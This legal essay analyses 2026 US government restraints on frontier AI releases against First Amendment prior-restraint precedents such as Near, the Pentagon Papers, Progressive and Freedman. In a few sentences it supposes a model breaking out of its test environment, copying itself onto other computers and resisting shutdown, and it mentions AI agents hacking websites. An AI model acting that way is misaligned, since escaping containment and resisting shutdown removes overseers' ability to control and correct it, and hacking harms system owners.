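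Lutnick's letter lifting the controls recorded three commitments from Anthropic: to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The letter reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a suit against the order, notes that the letter set no criteria for reimposing the requirement and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Anthropic therefore has reason to consult the department before its next launch, even though no rule requires it to.

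### The request to OpenAI and the framework

OpenAI received a request, and no order to the company has become public. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and Sam Altman spoke with Lutnick two days before the launch. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. Axios reported that OpenAI had expected it might have to stagger the release, but had not expected officials to approve each customer. OpenAI described this more mildly in public, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, reported that the White House cleared the wide release after technical tests and talks with the company's executives.

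By mid-July, the administration was deciding which companies would get early access to the newest models, according to CNBC's sources in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made that choice themselves. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve private companies' releases. That seems to conflict with Lutnick's announcement about Fable, unless the official meant only models that need no export license.

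On August 4, the administration met at the White House with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others to review the framework that the June order had called for. The companies agreed to it, according to Nolan (2026) in Fortune, but the administration decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI…*, asked which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

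The last step was the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*), an accord that Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed on September 29. The signers included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. They agreed to adopt internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them, and have a committee of each company's board review the results (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). None of these three measures makes a release depend on government approval. The accord suggests that it may eventually make sense to turn them into law.

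| Event in 2026 | Form | Legal power invoked | Could the developer lawfully refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on wider access to Mythos, spring | Refusal by the White House | None made public | Probably |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12 | Order imposing a license requirement | Export Control Reform Act and its regulations | No, unless a court set the order aside |
| GPT-5.6, June | Request | None made public | Yes |
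| Review framework, August | Unpublished agreement | Executive Order 14409 | Yes, according to the administration |
| Accord, September 29 | Signed commitment | None; Trump called it "morally binding" | Yes |

### When a request becomes a restraint

The Fable order was a restraint in form because it required a license and threatened punishment for going without one, although it came three days after launch. Whether it restrained expression is a separate question. The other episodes raise the problem that officials can sometimes suppress speech without ordering anyone to do anything, which the Supreme Court has addressed outside AI.

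*Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) concerned a commission that Rhode Island created to protect young people from objectionable reading. The commission could not ban books, but it sent distributors lists of titles it considered unsuitable for readers under 18, thanked them in advance for cooperating, and reminded them that it could recommend obscenity prosecutions. Police officers then visited to ask what the distributors had done. One distributor stopped selling the listed books and returned its unsold copies. The Court held that the system was an unconstitutional prior restraint. Rhode Island argued that distributors were free to ignore the commission's advice, but the Court looked at how the system worked in practice and reasoned that people "do not lightly disregard" an official's thinly veiled threat of prosecution. It also objected that the commission's standards were vague and that distributors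 got neither a hearing nor prompt review by a judge.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) updated the test. After a school shooting, Maria Vullo, then the head of New York's financial regulator, urged banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with gun-rights groups. The NRA alleged that she also privately told executives at Lloyd's, the insurance market, that she would be lenient about unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the groups. The Supreme Court unanimously held that the NRA could pursue its First Amendment claim. Officials may criticize speech and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not threaten to use government power to punish or suppress it. Courts distinguish persuasion from threats by considering the official's wording, tone and power over the recipient, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned bad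 consequences for refusing.

In the case of GPT-5.6, these factors favor different sides. The wording favors the government because both sides called it a request and no report describes an explicit threat. The government's power favors OpenAI because the Commerce Department had shown two weeks earlier that it could force a leading model offline in an evening. If Sacks's account of the Fable dispute is right, that order came after Anthropic turned down a request. The evidence about what OpenAI perceived is mixed. According to The Information, Altman told employees that a limited preview was the best way to get the model widely released soon, which suggests that he expected refusal to delay the release further. But OpenAI was cooperating with the government before the Fable order, and Fortune noted that the company described its own situation as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's.

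A complaint based on these facts might survive a motion to dismiss, which was all the Court decided in *Vullo*. Winning would be harder, because the plaintiff would have to show both that the government made a threat and that it was trying to suppress expression. Officials in Rhode Island and New York objected to what someone was publishing or advocating, whereas the stated reason for limiting GPT-5.6 was its skill at hacking. The claim would fail if a court regarded the limit as a safety measure unrelated to speech.

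The framework is harder to judge because its terms are secret. If a company skipped the review and launched its model without consequences, that would be good evidence that the framework is voluntary. If officials responded with an export letter, the framework would look much more like the Rhode Island commission. The accord is the least likely of the group to count as coercion, given what the companies promised, although the signers knew how much power the administration had over them. That power goes beyond export controls. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law specialist whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that the government can get much the same result as a mandate by making cooperation with testing one of the conditions for selling to federal agencies.

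### Who could sue

Courts act only when someone with a concrete injury brings a case, and a developer that agrees to a short delay has little reason to bring one. Suing could damage its relations with a regulator and major customer, and the model would probably be on sale before the judge ruled. Genuine consent would also defeat the claim. Anthropic had the clearest grounds to sue over the June order and was already fighting the administration in court over another matter, but it negotiated instead of joining its customer's suit.

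That customer was Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models. Some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada, so the order applied to them directly. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that Legion sued in federal court in Washington on June 23, calling the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the department's powers and that the models' answers are informational materials, which Congress has exempted from certain emergency economic controls. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on either argument.

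Other users could try to sue, and *Bantam Books* gives them some support. The distributor that gave in to the commission in that case did not sue, but the Court let four publishers do so, partly because a distributor that loses a few titles may not find a lawsuit worth the trouble. A developer that accepts a two-week delay is in much the same position. But a user is more like a reader than a publisher, and the Court was stricter with readers in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024). It rejected a suit by people who claimed that federal officials had pressed social media companies to remove posts, because they had not shown that the officials, rather than the companies' own policies, were likely to cause them future harm. Plaintiffs who complained of losing the chance to read other people's posts needed a concrete, specific connection to the speaker.

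A paying customer whose product stops working has such a connection. Proving the cause would also be easier than in *Murthy*, since OpenAI openly stated that it limited the preview at the government's request. Timing is the greater obstacle, because a court may dismiss the case as moot once the model is available. Courts make an exception when a defendant stops a challenged practice but could easily resume it, and Lutnick's explicit reservation of the right to do so would have helped Legion had it continued. A challenge to an export order faces a further barrier, because Congress exempted decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from ordinary review under the Administrative Procedure Act. That leaves constitutional claims and the difficult argument that an agency acted entirely outside its powers.

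### Why a compulsory system would probably need a statute

A president can require private companies to get licenses only if the Constitution or Congress grants that power. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must have clear authorization from Congress. The power to decide whether Americans may use each new frontier model would very likely qualify, and Congress wrote export law with transfers to foreigners in mind. The government could argue that courts should defer more on national security, but that argument became weaker in February 2026, when the Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that an emergency-powers law did not let the president impose tariffs, although only three justices relied on the major questions doctrine.

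Several of the bills in Congress would supply the missing authority. Anthropic's statement protesting the June order also supported giving the government power to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A statute would not settle the First Amendment question, but it would make a ruling on it more likely. Courts prefer to avoid constitutional issues when they can decide a case on other grounds. Without a statute, a judge could find that the Commerce Department had exceeded its powers and would then not need to consider whether its order was a prior restraint.

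### Security, favoritism and retaliation

Supporters of federal review argue that a few weeks' delay is a small sacrifice for keeping powerful hacking tools from criminals and foreign spies. The delay also gives the people who run banks, hospitals and power grids time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers find them with the same model. Mowshowitz thinks a formal system of prior restraint, limited to the most capable models and hard to abuse, may already be necessary. CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, suggests that voluntary schemes may need some coercive power behind them. However, it criticizes the Fable order for disabling a model that the US and UK governments had reviewed before launch.

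Delay also has security drawbacks. The EFF, a digital-rights group, cites an open letter in which cybersecurity experts warned that the Fable restrictions kept defenders from using the best models to find flaws before attackers do. How strong the case for waiting is therefore depends on who gets access in the meantime, which the government now partly decides.

Critics say that choice leaves room for favoritism. A company that has read the framework can build its models and schedule its launches around it, while others must guess. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that developers of open-source models had largely been left guessing. The administration might have good reason to keep its cyber tests classified, since publishing them could help developers game the results or show attackers what to look for. But that does not explain why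 it would also keep the deadlines, the eligibility rules and the name of the official who decides secret.

The fear of retaliation centers on Anthropic. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order as further proof that the Pentagon had been right to break with the company, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on models with comparable hacking capabilities. OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that Anthropic sued, alleging punishment for its views. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal court in California found one designation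 unconstitutional retaliation in August, but a federal appeals court upheld a parallel one under a different law in September.

Neither ruling decided why the Commerce Department acted in June. The request to OpenAI two weeks later is some evidence against a vendetta toward Anthropic, since it held back a rival's model over similar abilities. Still, OpenAI negotiated a limited launch, while Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply with an order backed by criminal penalties.

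## Near v. Minnesota and the exception for grave, immediate harm

If a court had ruled on the Fable order and found that it restrained expression, the government could still have argued that the danger justified the restraint. The Supreme Court first described such an exception in 1931, in Near v. Minnesota, a case about a Minneapolis scandal sheet. Judges have rarely found that the exception applied. In the best-known example, a trial judge in 1979 barred a magazine from publishing an article on the hydrogen bomb.

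### The newspaper and the nuisance law

The *Saturday Press* published nine issues in the fall of 1927. According to Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes's opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the articles claimed that a Jewish gangster controlled gambling, bootlegging and racketeering in Minneapolis while officials neglected their duties. The articles accused the police chief, Frank Brunskill, of graft and the county attorney, Floyd Olson, of failing to act. Much of the writing was crudely antisemitic. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Near v. Minnesota (1931)* reports that Brunskill kept the paper off newsstands for "inciting to riot". Olson then sued to close it.

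The county attorney relied on a 1925 state law that made it a public nuisance to regularly publish a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory newspaper". A judge could shut down such a paper and forbid its publishers to start another like it. Anyone who disobeyed the order risked a $1,000 fine or a year in jail. The state did not have to prove that any article was false. A publisher could avoid an injunction only by showing that the articles were true and that he had printed them with good motives and for justifiable ends. The trial judge permanently barred the owner, Jay Near, from publishing any malicious, scandalous or defamatory newspaper, under any name.

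The Supreme Court struck down the law as applied to Near by five votes to four. MinnPost's *Rejecting prior restraint* (2016) reports that before the ruling Olson, by then governor, had prodded the legislature to discuss repeal, and that the state house voted for it but the senate blocked it.

The justices disagreed about whether the law imposed a prior restraint at all. Minnesota had no licensing office, and no official read the paper before it went to press. Justice Pierce Butler argued in dissent that a previous restraint meant control by licensers like those England once had. In his view, the state had only stopped a business that a court had found harmful based on what it had already published.

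Hughes looked at how the law worked in practice. Once the order was in place, Near could accuse officials again only if he could satisfy a judge that the new paper was acceptable, and he risked jail if he failed. Hughes called this "the essence of censorship". He added that if a state could make a publisher prove his truthfulness and motives to a judge, it could equally make him prove them to an administrative officer before he printed anything.

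An AI license fits the narrow definition of prior restraint in Butler's dissent better than Minnesota's law did. If releasing a model is expression, requiring developers to wait for a federal regulator's approval would meet that definition. Hughes's broader definition would also cover an order that withdraws a model after launch and forbids the developer to offer it again.

### The exceptions Hughes named

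Hughes accepted that the protection against prior restraint has limits, but only in exceptional cases. He gave these examples:

- in wartime, obstruction of military recruiting, or publication of the sailing dates of troop transports or the number and location of troops
- obscene publications
- incitement to violence or to the forcible overthrow of the government

Hughes also quoted an earlier opinion's remark that free speech does not protect "words that may have all the effect of force". He left open whether courts could stop a publication to protect private rights.

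None of these exceptions applied to the *Saturday Press*, so the Court did not need them to decide the case. Its remarks about them are therefore dicta, which later courts may follow but do not have to. The government's power to suppress dangerous information in advance began as a passing example about ships, and later judges have disagreed about how far it extends.

### The Pentagon Papers and the source of the test

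In June 1971, the government asked the courts to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a classified history of US decisions on Vietnam. It relied on the president's inherent powers, since no statute authorized such an order. The U.S. Supreme Court's *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971) went against the government by six votes to three. The unsigned opinion for the Court is three paragraphs long. It repeats the "heavy presumption" against prior restraints from *Bantam Books* and concludes that the government had not met its burden, without explaining what would have met it. The six justices in the majority each wrote separately:

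| Opinion | Who agreed with it | When a court may stop the press from publishing |
|---|---|---|
| Black | Douglas | Never |
| Douglas | Black | Never, at least without a declared war |
| Brennan | Nobody else | When the government proves that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately cause" something like the loss of a troopship at sea |
| Stewart | White | When disclosure "will surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people |
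| White | Stewart | When the government meets a very heavy burden, which it had not done here, "at least" without authorization from Congress |
| Marshall | Nobody else | Not when Congress has declined to give the government that power |

The phrase "direct, immediate, and irreparable" comes from Justice Potter Stewart, writing for himself and one colleague. Some writing on AI credits it to the whole Court. Mark and Scher, for example, cite the unsigned opinion for it. The mistake is understandable, because five of the six justices in the majority would have required at least that much from a government acting without a statute. Lawyers therefore often treat Stewart's phrase as the working test. Stewart applied it strictly. He was convinced that the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, and Justice Byron White was confident that publication would do substantial damage,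 but both voted for the newspapers.

Several votes in the Pentagon Papers case depended on what Congress had done, which matters for AI licensing. Byron White emphasized the lack of a statute, Thurgood Marshall based his whole opinion on it, and Potter Stewart wrote that if Congress passed a specific law, the courts would have to rule on that law. Only Hugo Black, William Douglas and William Brennan took positions that would clearly have invalidated a restraint that Congress had authorized but that rested on uncertain harm. A licensing statute would give the government congressional support that the Nixon administration lacked. That support would not make the statute valid, since the First Amendment binds Congress too, but it would make the case a weaker precedent against licensing than the usual summary implies.

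### Nebraska Press and the weighing of risk

Five years later, the Court framed the question in terms that sound much more favorable to the government. After a man allegedly murdered six members of a family in a Nebraska town of about 850 people, a judge barred the press from reporting his confessions until after jury selection. In *Nebraska Press Association v. Stuart* (1976), Chief Justice Warren Burger reviewed the order using a formula from Judge Learned Hand, under which a court asks whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies restricting speech as much as is necessary to avoid the danger.

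Hand devised the formula in 1950, when he upheld the convictions of Communist Party leaders for conspiring to advocate the overthrow of the government. To apply it, Burger considered how much news coverage there would be, whether other measures could limit the damage, and how well a ban would work.

The Nebraska order failed on these points. The trial judge could reasonably expect heavy publicity, but its effect on jurors who had not yet been chosen was speculative. He had not found that moving or postponing the trial, questioning jurors carefully or isolating them would fail to protect the defendant. A ban might not have worked anyway, because rumors would have spread by word of mouth in such a small town and might have been worse than accurate reporting. The justices were unanimous about the result, though CECC notes that they disagreed about whether such orders could ever be valid.

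Burger's opinion leaves it somewhat unclear how likely the government must show the harm to be. Hand's formula suggests that a very grave harm could justify a restraint even if it is unlikely. Yet Burger concluded that the state had not proved the likelihood of harm with "the degree of certainty our cases on prior restraint require". He may have meant that the government must always reach some high level of certainty before any weighing begins, or that the necessary certainty depends on the stakes, which in Nebraska were one man's fair trial. The Court had no reason to decide how much certainty it would require if the possible harm were a million deaths.

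Burger also rejected the argument that the order was mild because it only postponed publication. He wrote that editors may choose to hold a story while they check it, but a delay the government imposes is different. The same reasoning would apply against a claim that a 21-day or 45-day wait for a new model is too short to count as a restraint, provided that the model is protected expression.

### The hydrogen bomb article

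The government won once, in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written an article for *The Progressive*, a political magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He and his editors wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was futile. In February 1979 the magazine sent the Department of Energy a copy to check the technical details. The department replied that much of the article was secret under the Atomic Energy Act and offered to help rewrite those parts. When the magazine refused, the government sued.

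Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order on March 9 and a preliminary injunction on March 26. He acknowledged that "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement" and that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he found that the article could help a medium-sized country avoid false starts and build a bomb sooner. The magazine argued that Morland had used information any diligent person could find. Warren answered that picking out the relevant pieces and fitting them together took skill, and that no public source described the American design correctly.

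Warren then reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe a cherished freedom, though a later court could correct the mistake, while wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". Because of this "disparity of risk", he placed the article in the same category as troop movements in wartime. He distinguished the Pentagon Papers as history that threatened mainly embarrassment, and stressed that this time Congress had passed a statute covering the information. He also concluded that the government had met Stewart's test, which he correctly credited to two justices.

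It is hard to see how Warren's reasoning met Stewart's test, which required damage that would "surely" follow, directly and immediately. By Warren's own account, an unnamed country with the necessary industry and scientists could perhaps finish a bomb sooner, and this might someday contribute to a nuclear war. He used Stewart's words, but his reasoning was much closer to Hand's formula.

No higher court reviewed that reasoning. In September 1979 the Madison *Press Connection* printed a letter containing the key ideas, and the government dropped its case the next day (Babcock and O'Toole, 1979, *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, *Washington Post*). The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. *The Progressive* published the article that November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*.

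The ruling has little force as precedent because a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts. It was also preliminary, so the government had to show only a reasonable likelihood that it would eventually win. A lawyer defending an AI restriction could cite the case as an example of a careful judge who was unwilling to risk mass death, though opposing counsel could point out that the secret became public anyway.

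### Applying the exception to a model

If releasing a model is protected expression and a court applies Stewart's test, the government would have to prove each part of the test.

**Certainty.** Before a release, officials mainly have test results, which might show that a model can write working attack code or guide a novice through making a toxin. To conclude that the release would lead to a catastrophe, they have to predict that someone who wants to cause one will choose this model, get past its safeguards, obtain whatever materials and skills it can't supply, and avoid the police. Amazon's researchers had shown that Fable could help find and exploit software flaws, but the public evidence did not include a planned attack. Brennan would have dismissed a case built on such predictions. He objected that the government had claimed only that the Pentagon Papers "could", "might" or "may" do harm,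 and wrote that the First Amendment does not allow prior restraints on the press based on "surmise or conjecture".

Mark and Scher reach a similar conclusion about a related policy, classifying dangerous AI research. They regard it as the same type of restraint as the order against *The Progressive*, and expect it to survive only where the government has hard evidence. They point out that everyone knew in 1979 what a hydrogen bomb could do, but nobody had demonstrated comparable destruction by AI when they wrote in September 2025. The evidence has since grown, and a year later senators could cite AI agents that had hacked into public websites. This helps the government show that the danger is real, but the government still has to connect the danger to the particular model it wants to stop.

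Some evidence might meet Stewart's test. Intelligence that a terrorist group had everything it needed for a biological weapon except a model's help would come close to the troopship example. Evidence that a model had repeatedly broken out of its test environment and attacked real systems might also come close. But to use the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need only "adequate evidence" of an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could therefore comply with the Act and still fall well short of Stewart's test.

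When a developer releases a model, any harm would usually come through a later user. That alone doesn't settle whether the harm is direct enough for the exception, because a newspaper that prints a ship's sailing date also does harm only through the enemy who sinks it. Publication counts as a direct cause in that example because a known enemy is already at war, is looking for the ship and needs nothing else from the newspaper. The more a criminal would still have to do after consulting a model, the weaker the comparison becomes.

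How soon the harm could follow a model's release also matters. A hacker could use a new model's attack code within hours, while a biological weapon might take months of laboratory work, during which the police could intervene. On immediacy alone, the government's case for restraint would be stronger for hacking than for biological weapons, even though a biological attack could kill far more people.

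A model might also cause harm by its own actions, for instance if it copied itself onto other computers and resisted attempts to shut it down. This harm would be more direct because it would not depend on another person's decision after the release. It would also be harder to predict, because officials would have to forecast how the model will behave in untested conditions. The government could also argue that a model acting this way is not speaking, and Hughes's line about words with the effect of force slightly supports that argument.

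Irreparability is the easiest part for the government to prove. Deaths cannot be undone, and neither can an open-weight release. Justice White doubted that an injunction could do much about the Pentagon Papers because many people already had them. With model weights, the government has to act before publication.

A developer can end access through an API at any time, unlike access to published weights. Nobody can take back answers the model has already given, so a single session could still do permanent damage. But this control makes a ban on release harder to justify, because a court following *Nebraska Press* would ask whether a lesser measure would be enough. The developer might release the model only through an API, screen requests about weapons, or give the owners of vulnerable systems time to repair them first. A judge could therefore uphold a ban on publishing a model's weights and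 consistently strike down a ban on offering the same model as a service.

A ban on releasing a model would also be harder to defend because of its breadth. In the *Progressive* case, the government wanted to remove only the technical passages, leaving the magazine free to publish the rest. A ban on release would block all of a model's uses, including the harmless ones, which makes its breadth closer to that of Minnesota's order against an entire newspaper. The ban would also achieve little if people could get the same help elsewhere. Justice Lewis Powell, concurring in *Nebraska Press*, would have rejected any restraint that publicity from other sources would make ineffective. Anthropic's report that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities as Fable would help a developer make this argument.

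The government could respond with Warren's observation that "time itself may be very important". Keeping an attack tool from criminals for two months might be worthwhile if hospitals and banks used that time to fix their software. Warren's point about Morland's skill also applies well to AI, because a model can find scattered facts and assemble them correctly for any user, as Morland did for his readers. A court that accepted Warren's view would not be satisfied by proof that each fact was already public.

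### An example with numbers

The gap between Stewart's test and Hand's formula is easiest to see with figures. All the figures in this example are invented.

Suppose officials estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that releasing a certain model will lead to an attack that kills a million people. The expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the toll:

1/1,000 × 1,000,000 = 1,000

There is also a 99.9% chance that the attack never happens. Nobody could say that the release will "surely" cause it, so the government loses under Stewart's test.

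Suppose a newspaper plans to print the sailing date of a ship carrying 1,000 soldiers, and the enemy is 95% likely to sink it as a result, killing everyone aboard. The expected toll is 950 deaths, slightly lower than for the model. Hughes thought nobody would question the government's power to stop publication in almost exactly this case. Under a test that demands near-certainty, the government may prevent the smaller expected loss but not the larger one.

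A judge using Hand's formula would take the expected 1,000 deaths seriously, but would also consider alternatives to a ban. Suppose the developer could offer the model only through an API with good filters, reducing the chance of an attack to 1 in 20,000 and the expected deaths to 50. The government would then have to justify a complete ban by the 50 additional lives it would be expected to save, and the judge would weigh those against everything people would lose by not having the model. A ban might still be justified, but less obviously.

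The calculation also depends heavily on a probability that nobody can measure well. If the true chance of an attack with the unrestricted model were 1 in 100,000, the expected toll would be 10. Capability tests can't reliably distinguish between those two estimates, because most of the uncertainty concerns what people will do with the model. An official could also get a large expected toll from a very small probability. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth gives an expected toll of 800, and no developer could disprove such an estimate. If a court accepted such figures without evidence, the government could block almost any frontier model.

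### Whether the exception suits catastrophic risk

Supporters of licensing can reply that judges developed the exception for a different kind of problem. The cases concerned one newspaper, one government study, one set of confessions and one magazine article. A judge could read the material, or at least know what it was about, and consider the effects of publishing it. A model's future answers do not exist when the developer asks to release it, and there is no limit to how many it will give.

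Judging each release separately can also hide the total risk. Suppose that 100 models each carry an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that kills a million people. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5%. The government would lose all 100 cases under Stewart's test, because each model alone would almost certainly not cause a catastrophe. A legislature that considers all 100 models together could reasonably find the 9.5% risk intolerable.

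The demand for certainty also makes more sense when society can recover from a mistake. If publicity ruins a trial, an appeals court can order a new one. With a sufficiently dangerous model, the government might not have conclusive proof until an attack occurred. Warren tried to address this problem with his "disparity of risk" reasoning, which is probably the best argument a defender of an AI restraint can take from the case law.

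But Warren's argument has the same weakness as the calculation with tiny probabilities. Once a judge accepts that annihilation is possible, wrongly allowing speech will always look worse than wrongly suppressing it, however unlikely annihilation is. Courts adopted a strict test partly because officials seeking suppression can usually describe a possible disaster, and judges are poorly placed to contradict them on secret or highly technical matters. In 1979 the Secretaries of State and Defense both warned that the article would harm national security, while other experts told the court that the danger was small. Warren himself remarked that wise and patriotic people held opposite opinions, and experts disagree at least as much about AI.

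A sensible middle position would require a lower probability of harm when the possible harm is greater, but the government would still need solid evidence of that probability and proof that lesser measures would fail. *Nebraska Press* can be read to allow this, although no Supreme Court majority has adopted that reading. Under this standard, the government would have a reasonable chance of blocking a particular model, especially an open-weight one, if strong test results supported its case.

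Even that reading would not justify a general licensing requirement. Under the exception, the government must prove that the specific thing it wants to stop is dangerous. A law like the MONITOR Act would make every covered developer wait, even when officials had no evidence that its model was dangerous. To defend such a law, the government would have to rely on a separate line of cases, beginning with the film censorship case *Freedman*, in which the Court allowed officials to review material in advance under strict procedures. Brennan thought those cases had no bearing on the Pentagon Papers, because they concerned obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect.

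## When a permit system for expression is lawful

Brennan had written *Freedman*, the most important of the film cases. The Supreme Court later applied parts of that ruling to licenses for adult bookstores, but held that content-neutral permits for events in parks need not follow it. Together, the permit cases set out when the government may make everyone wait for permission, including people whose expression turns out to be harmless.

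### Limits on an official's discretion

Alma Lovell, a Jehovah's Witness, handed out religious literature in Griffin, Georgia. A city ordinance required written permission from the city manager to distribute literature of any kind, and it listed no grounds for refusal. Lovell never asked for permission, and a court fined her $50, or 50 days in jail if she didn't pay. In *Lovell v. City of Griffin* (1938), the Supreme Court overturned her conviction without dissent. Hughes, who had written *Near* seven years earlier, concluded that the ordinance was void on its face, so Lovell could challenge it without first applying for a permit.

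Fifty years later, in *City of Lakewood v. Plain Dealer Publishing Co.* (1988), the Court explained why giving an official open-ended discretion is dangerous even if the official never abuses it. The mayor of Lakewood, Ohio, decided each year which publishers could place newspaper racks on city property. He had to give a reason for refusing, but almost any reason would do, and he could attach whatever terms he thought necessary and reasonable. Brennan, writing for four of the seven justices who took part, reasoned that a newspaper might soften its coverage of the mayor to protect its permit. Outsiders would struggle to detect this self-censorship, and the mayor could always come up with an acceptable reason for a refusal afterward. An AI developer could face more of this pressure than the newspaper did, since it might need approval for several models a year.

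Justice Brennan limited the *Lakewood* rule to licenses closely tied to expression or to conduct commonly associated with it. He contrasted newsrack permits with building permits, which officials can rarely use to censor anyone. The rule covers newsracks even though a newsrack is not itself speech, so a developer could argue that it also covers a model, even if the model is not speech, because people use it to write and to get information. The government would answer that a license based on a model's hacking ability is more like a building permit.

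### The safeguards for film censorship

In *Times Film Corp. v. City of Chicago* (1961), a distributor applied for a permit to show the film *Don Juan* but refused to let the city's censors see it. The company argued that Chicago could punish an obscene showing afterward but could never demand to see a film first. The Court rejected that argument, five to four. It decided only that such a demand is not always unconstitutional and did not approve the details of Chicago's procedure.

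Those details became the issue four years later. According to MTSU's *Freedman v. Maryland*, only four states and a few cities still censored films in 1962, when the Baltimore theater owner Ronald Freedman set out to test Maryland's law. He showed *Revenge at Daybreak*, an unobjectionable French film about the Irish revolution, without submitting it to the state's Board of Censors. Maryland prosecuted him, though it admitted that the board would have approved the film.

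In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction of an exhibitor who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censorship board. Maryland's law set no deadline for the board's decision. If the board rejected a film, the exhibitor had to persuade a court that the film was protected, and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that gave the timing, the first court ruling came after four months and the final victory on appeal after six. Justice Brennan wrote that because "the censor's business is to censor", a board may be less sensitive to free expression than a court. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case.

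Brennan did not forbid advance review. He held that it is valid only under these conditions:

1. The censor must prove that the film is expression the Constitution does not protect.
2. Within a "specified brief period", the censor must either issue a license or go to court to stop the showing.
3. Any restraint before a court's final decision may only preserve the status quo, for the shortest fixed period compatible with sound judicial resolution.
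4. The procedure must assure a prompt final decision by a court.

Lawyers usually combine the two time limits and count three *Freedman* safeguards. A statute, or an authoritative court interpretation of it, must guarantee them, so an official's promise to act quickly is not enough.

Brennan pointed to a possible model in a New York procedure for obscene books, under which a judge held a hearing within one day and ruled within two days after it ended, but he did not make that timetable mandatory. Because theaters schedule films well in advance, he suggested that a state could let distributors submit a film early enough for the courts to finish before opening night. Justices Douglas and Black would have banned all film censorship. Maryland rewrote its procedures and kept its censors until 1981.

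### When some of the safeguards drop away

In *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* (1990), the Court considered a Dallas license for sexually oriented businesses. The police chief had 30 days to decide on an application but could not approve it until health, fire and building inspectors had passed the premises, and the inspectors had no deadline. The Court found this unconstitutional because the city could delay a license indefinitely by putting off an inspection. S. 2938 has a similar weakness if "participate" means that a developer must wait for the Energy Department to finish its tests.

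Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for three justices, would have required Dallas to decide on each license application within a reasonable fixed time and provide prompt court review. She would not have required the city to go to court whenever it refused a license, or to carry the burden of proof there, because the city was checking an applicant's general qualifications, not judging a particular book or film. An applicant whose whole business depended on a license also had more reason to sue than a theater owner with one rejected film. Three other justices would have kept all the safeguards, so six agreed on the time limit and court review. Later courts have generally followed O'Connor.

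O'Connor's point about incentives is hard to apply to AI. A frontier model is worth far more than a bookstore, which should make its developer willing to sue. But the developer may hesitate because it also needs the regulator's approval for its next model and may want to sell to the government. In June 2026, Anthropic negotiated even though it had a great deal at stake.

Permit systems that don't depend on content need even fewer safeguards. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a permit requirement for park events with more than 50 people. A group that had received some permits for rallies to legalize marijuana, and been refused others, argued that the park district should have to sue each time it refused one. The Court unanimously disagreed, because the rule applied equally to soccer players and political activists, and no ground for refusal concerned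 what a speaker might say.

The park district still needed adequate standards to guide its officials, and a refused applicant needed effective court review. Chicago's system satisfied both. It listed 13 grounds for refusal, gave officials at most 28 days to decide and made them explain any refusal in writing. Justice Antonin Scalia added that waiving the rules for favored speakers would be unconstitutional, but that courts should address such favoritism if a pattern of it appeared.

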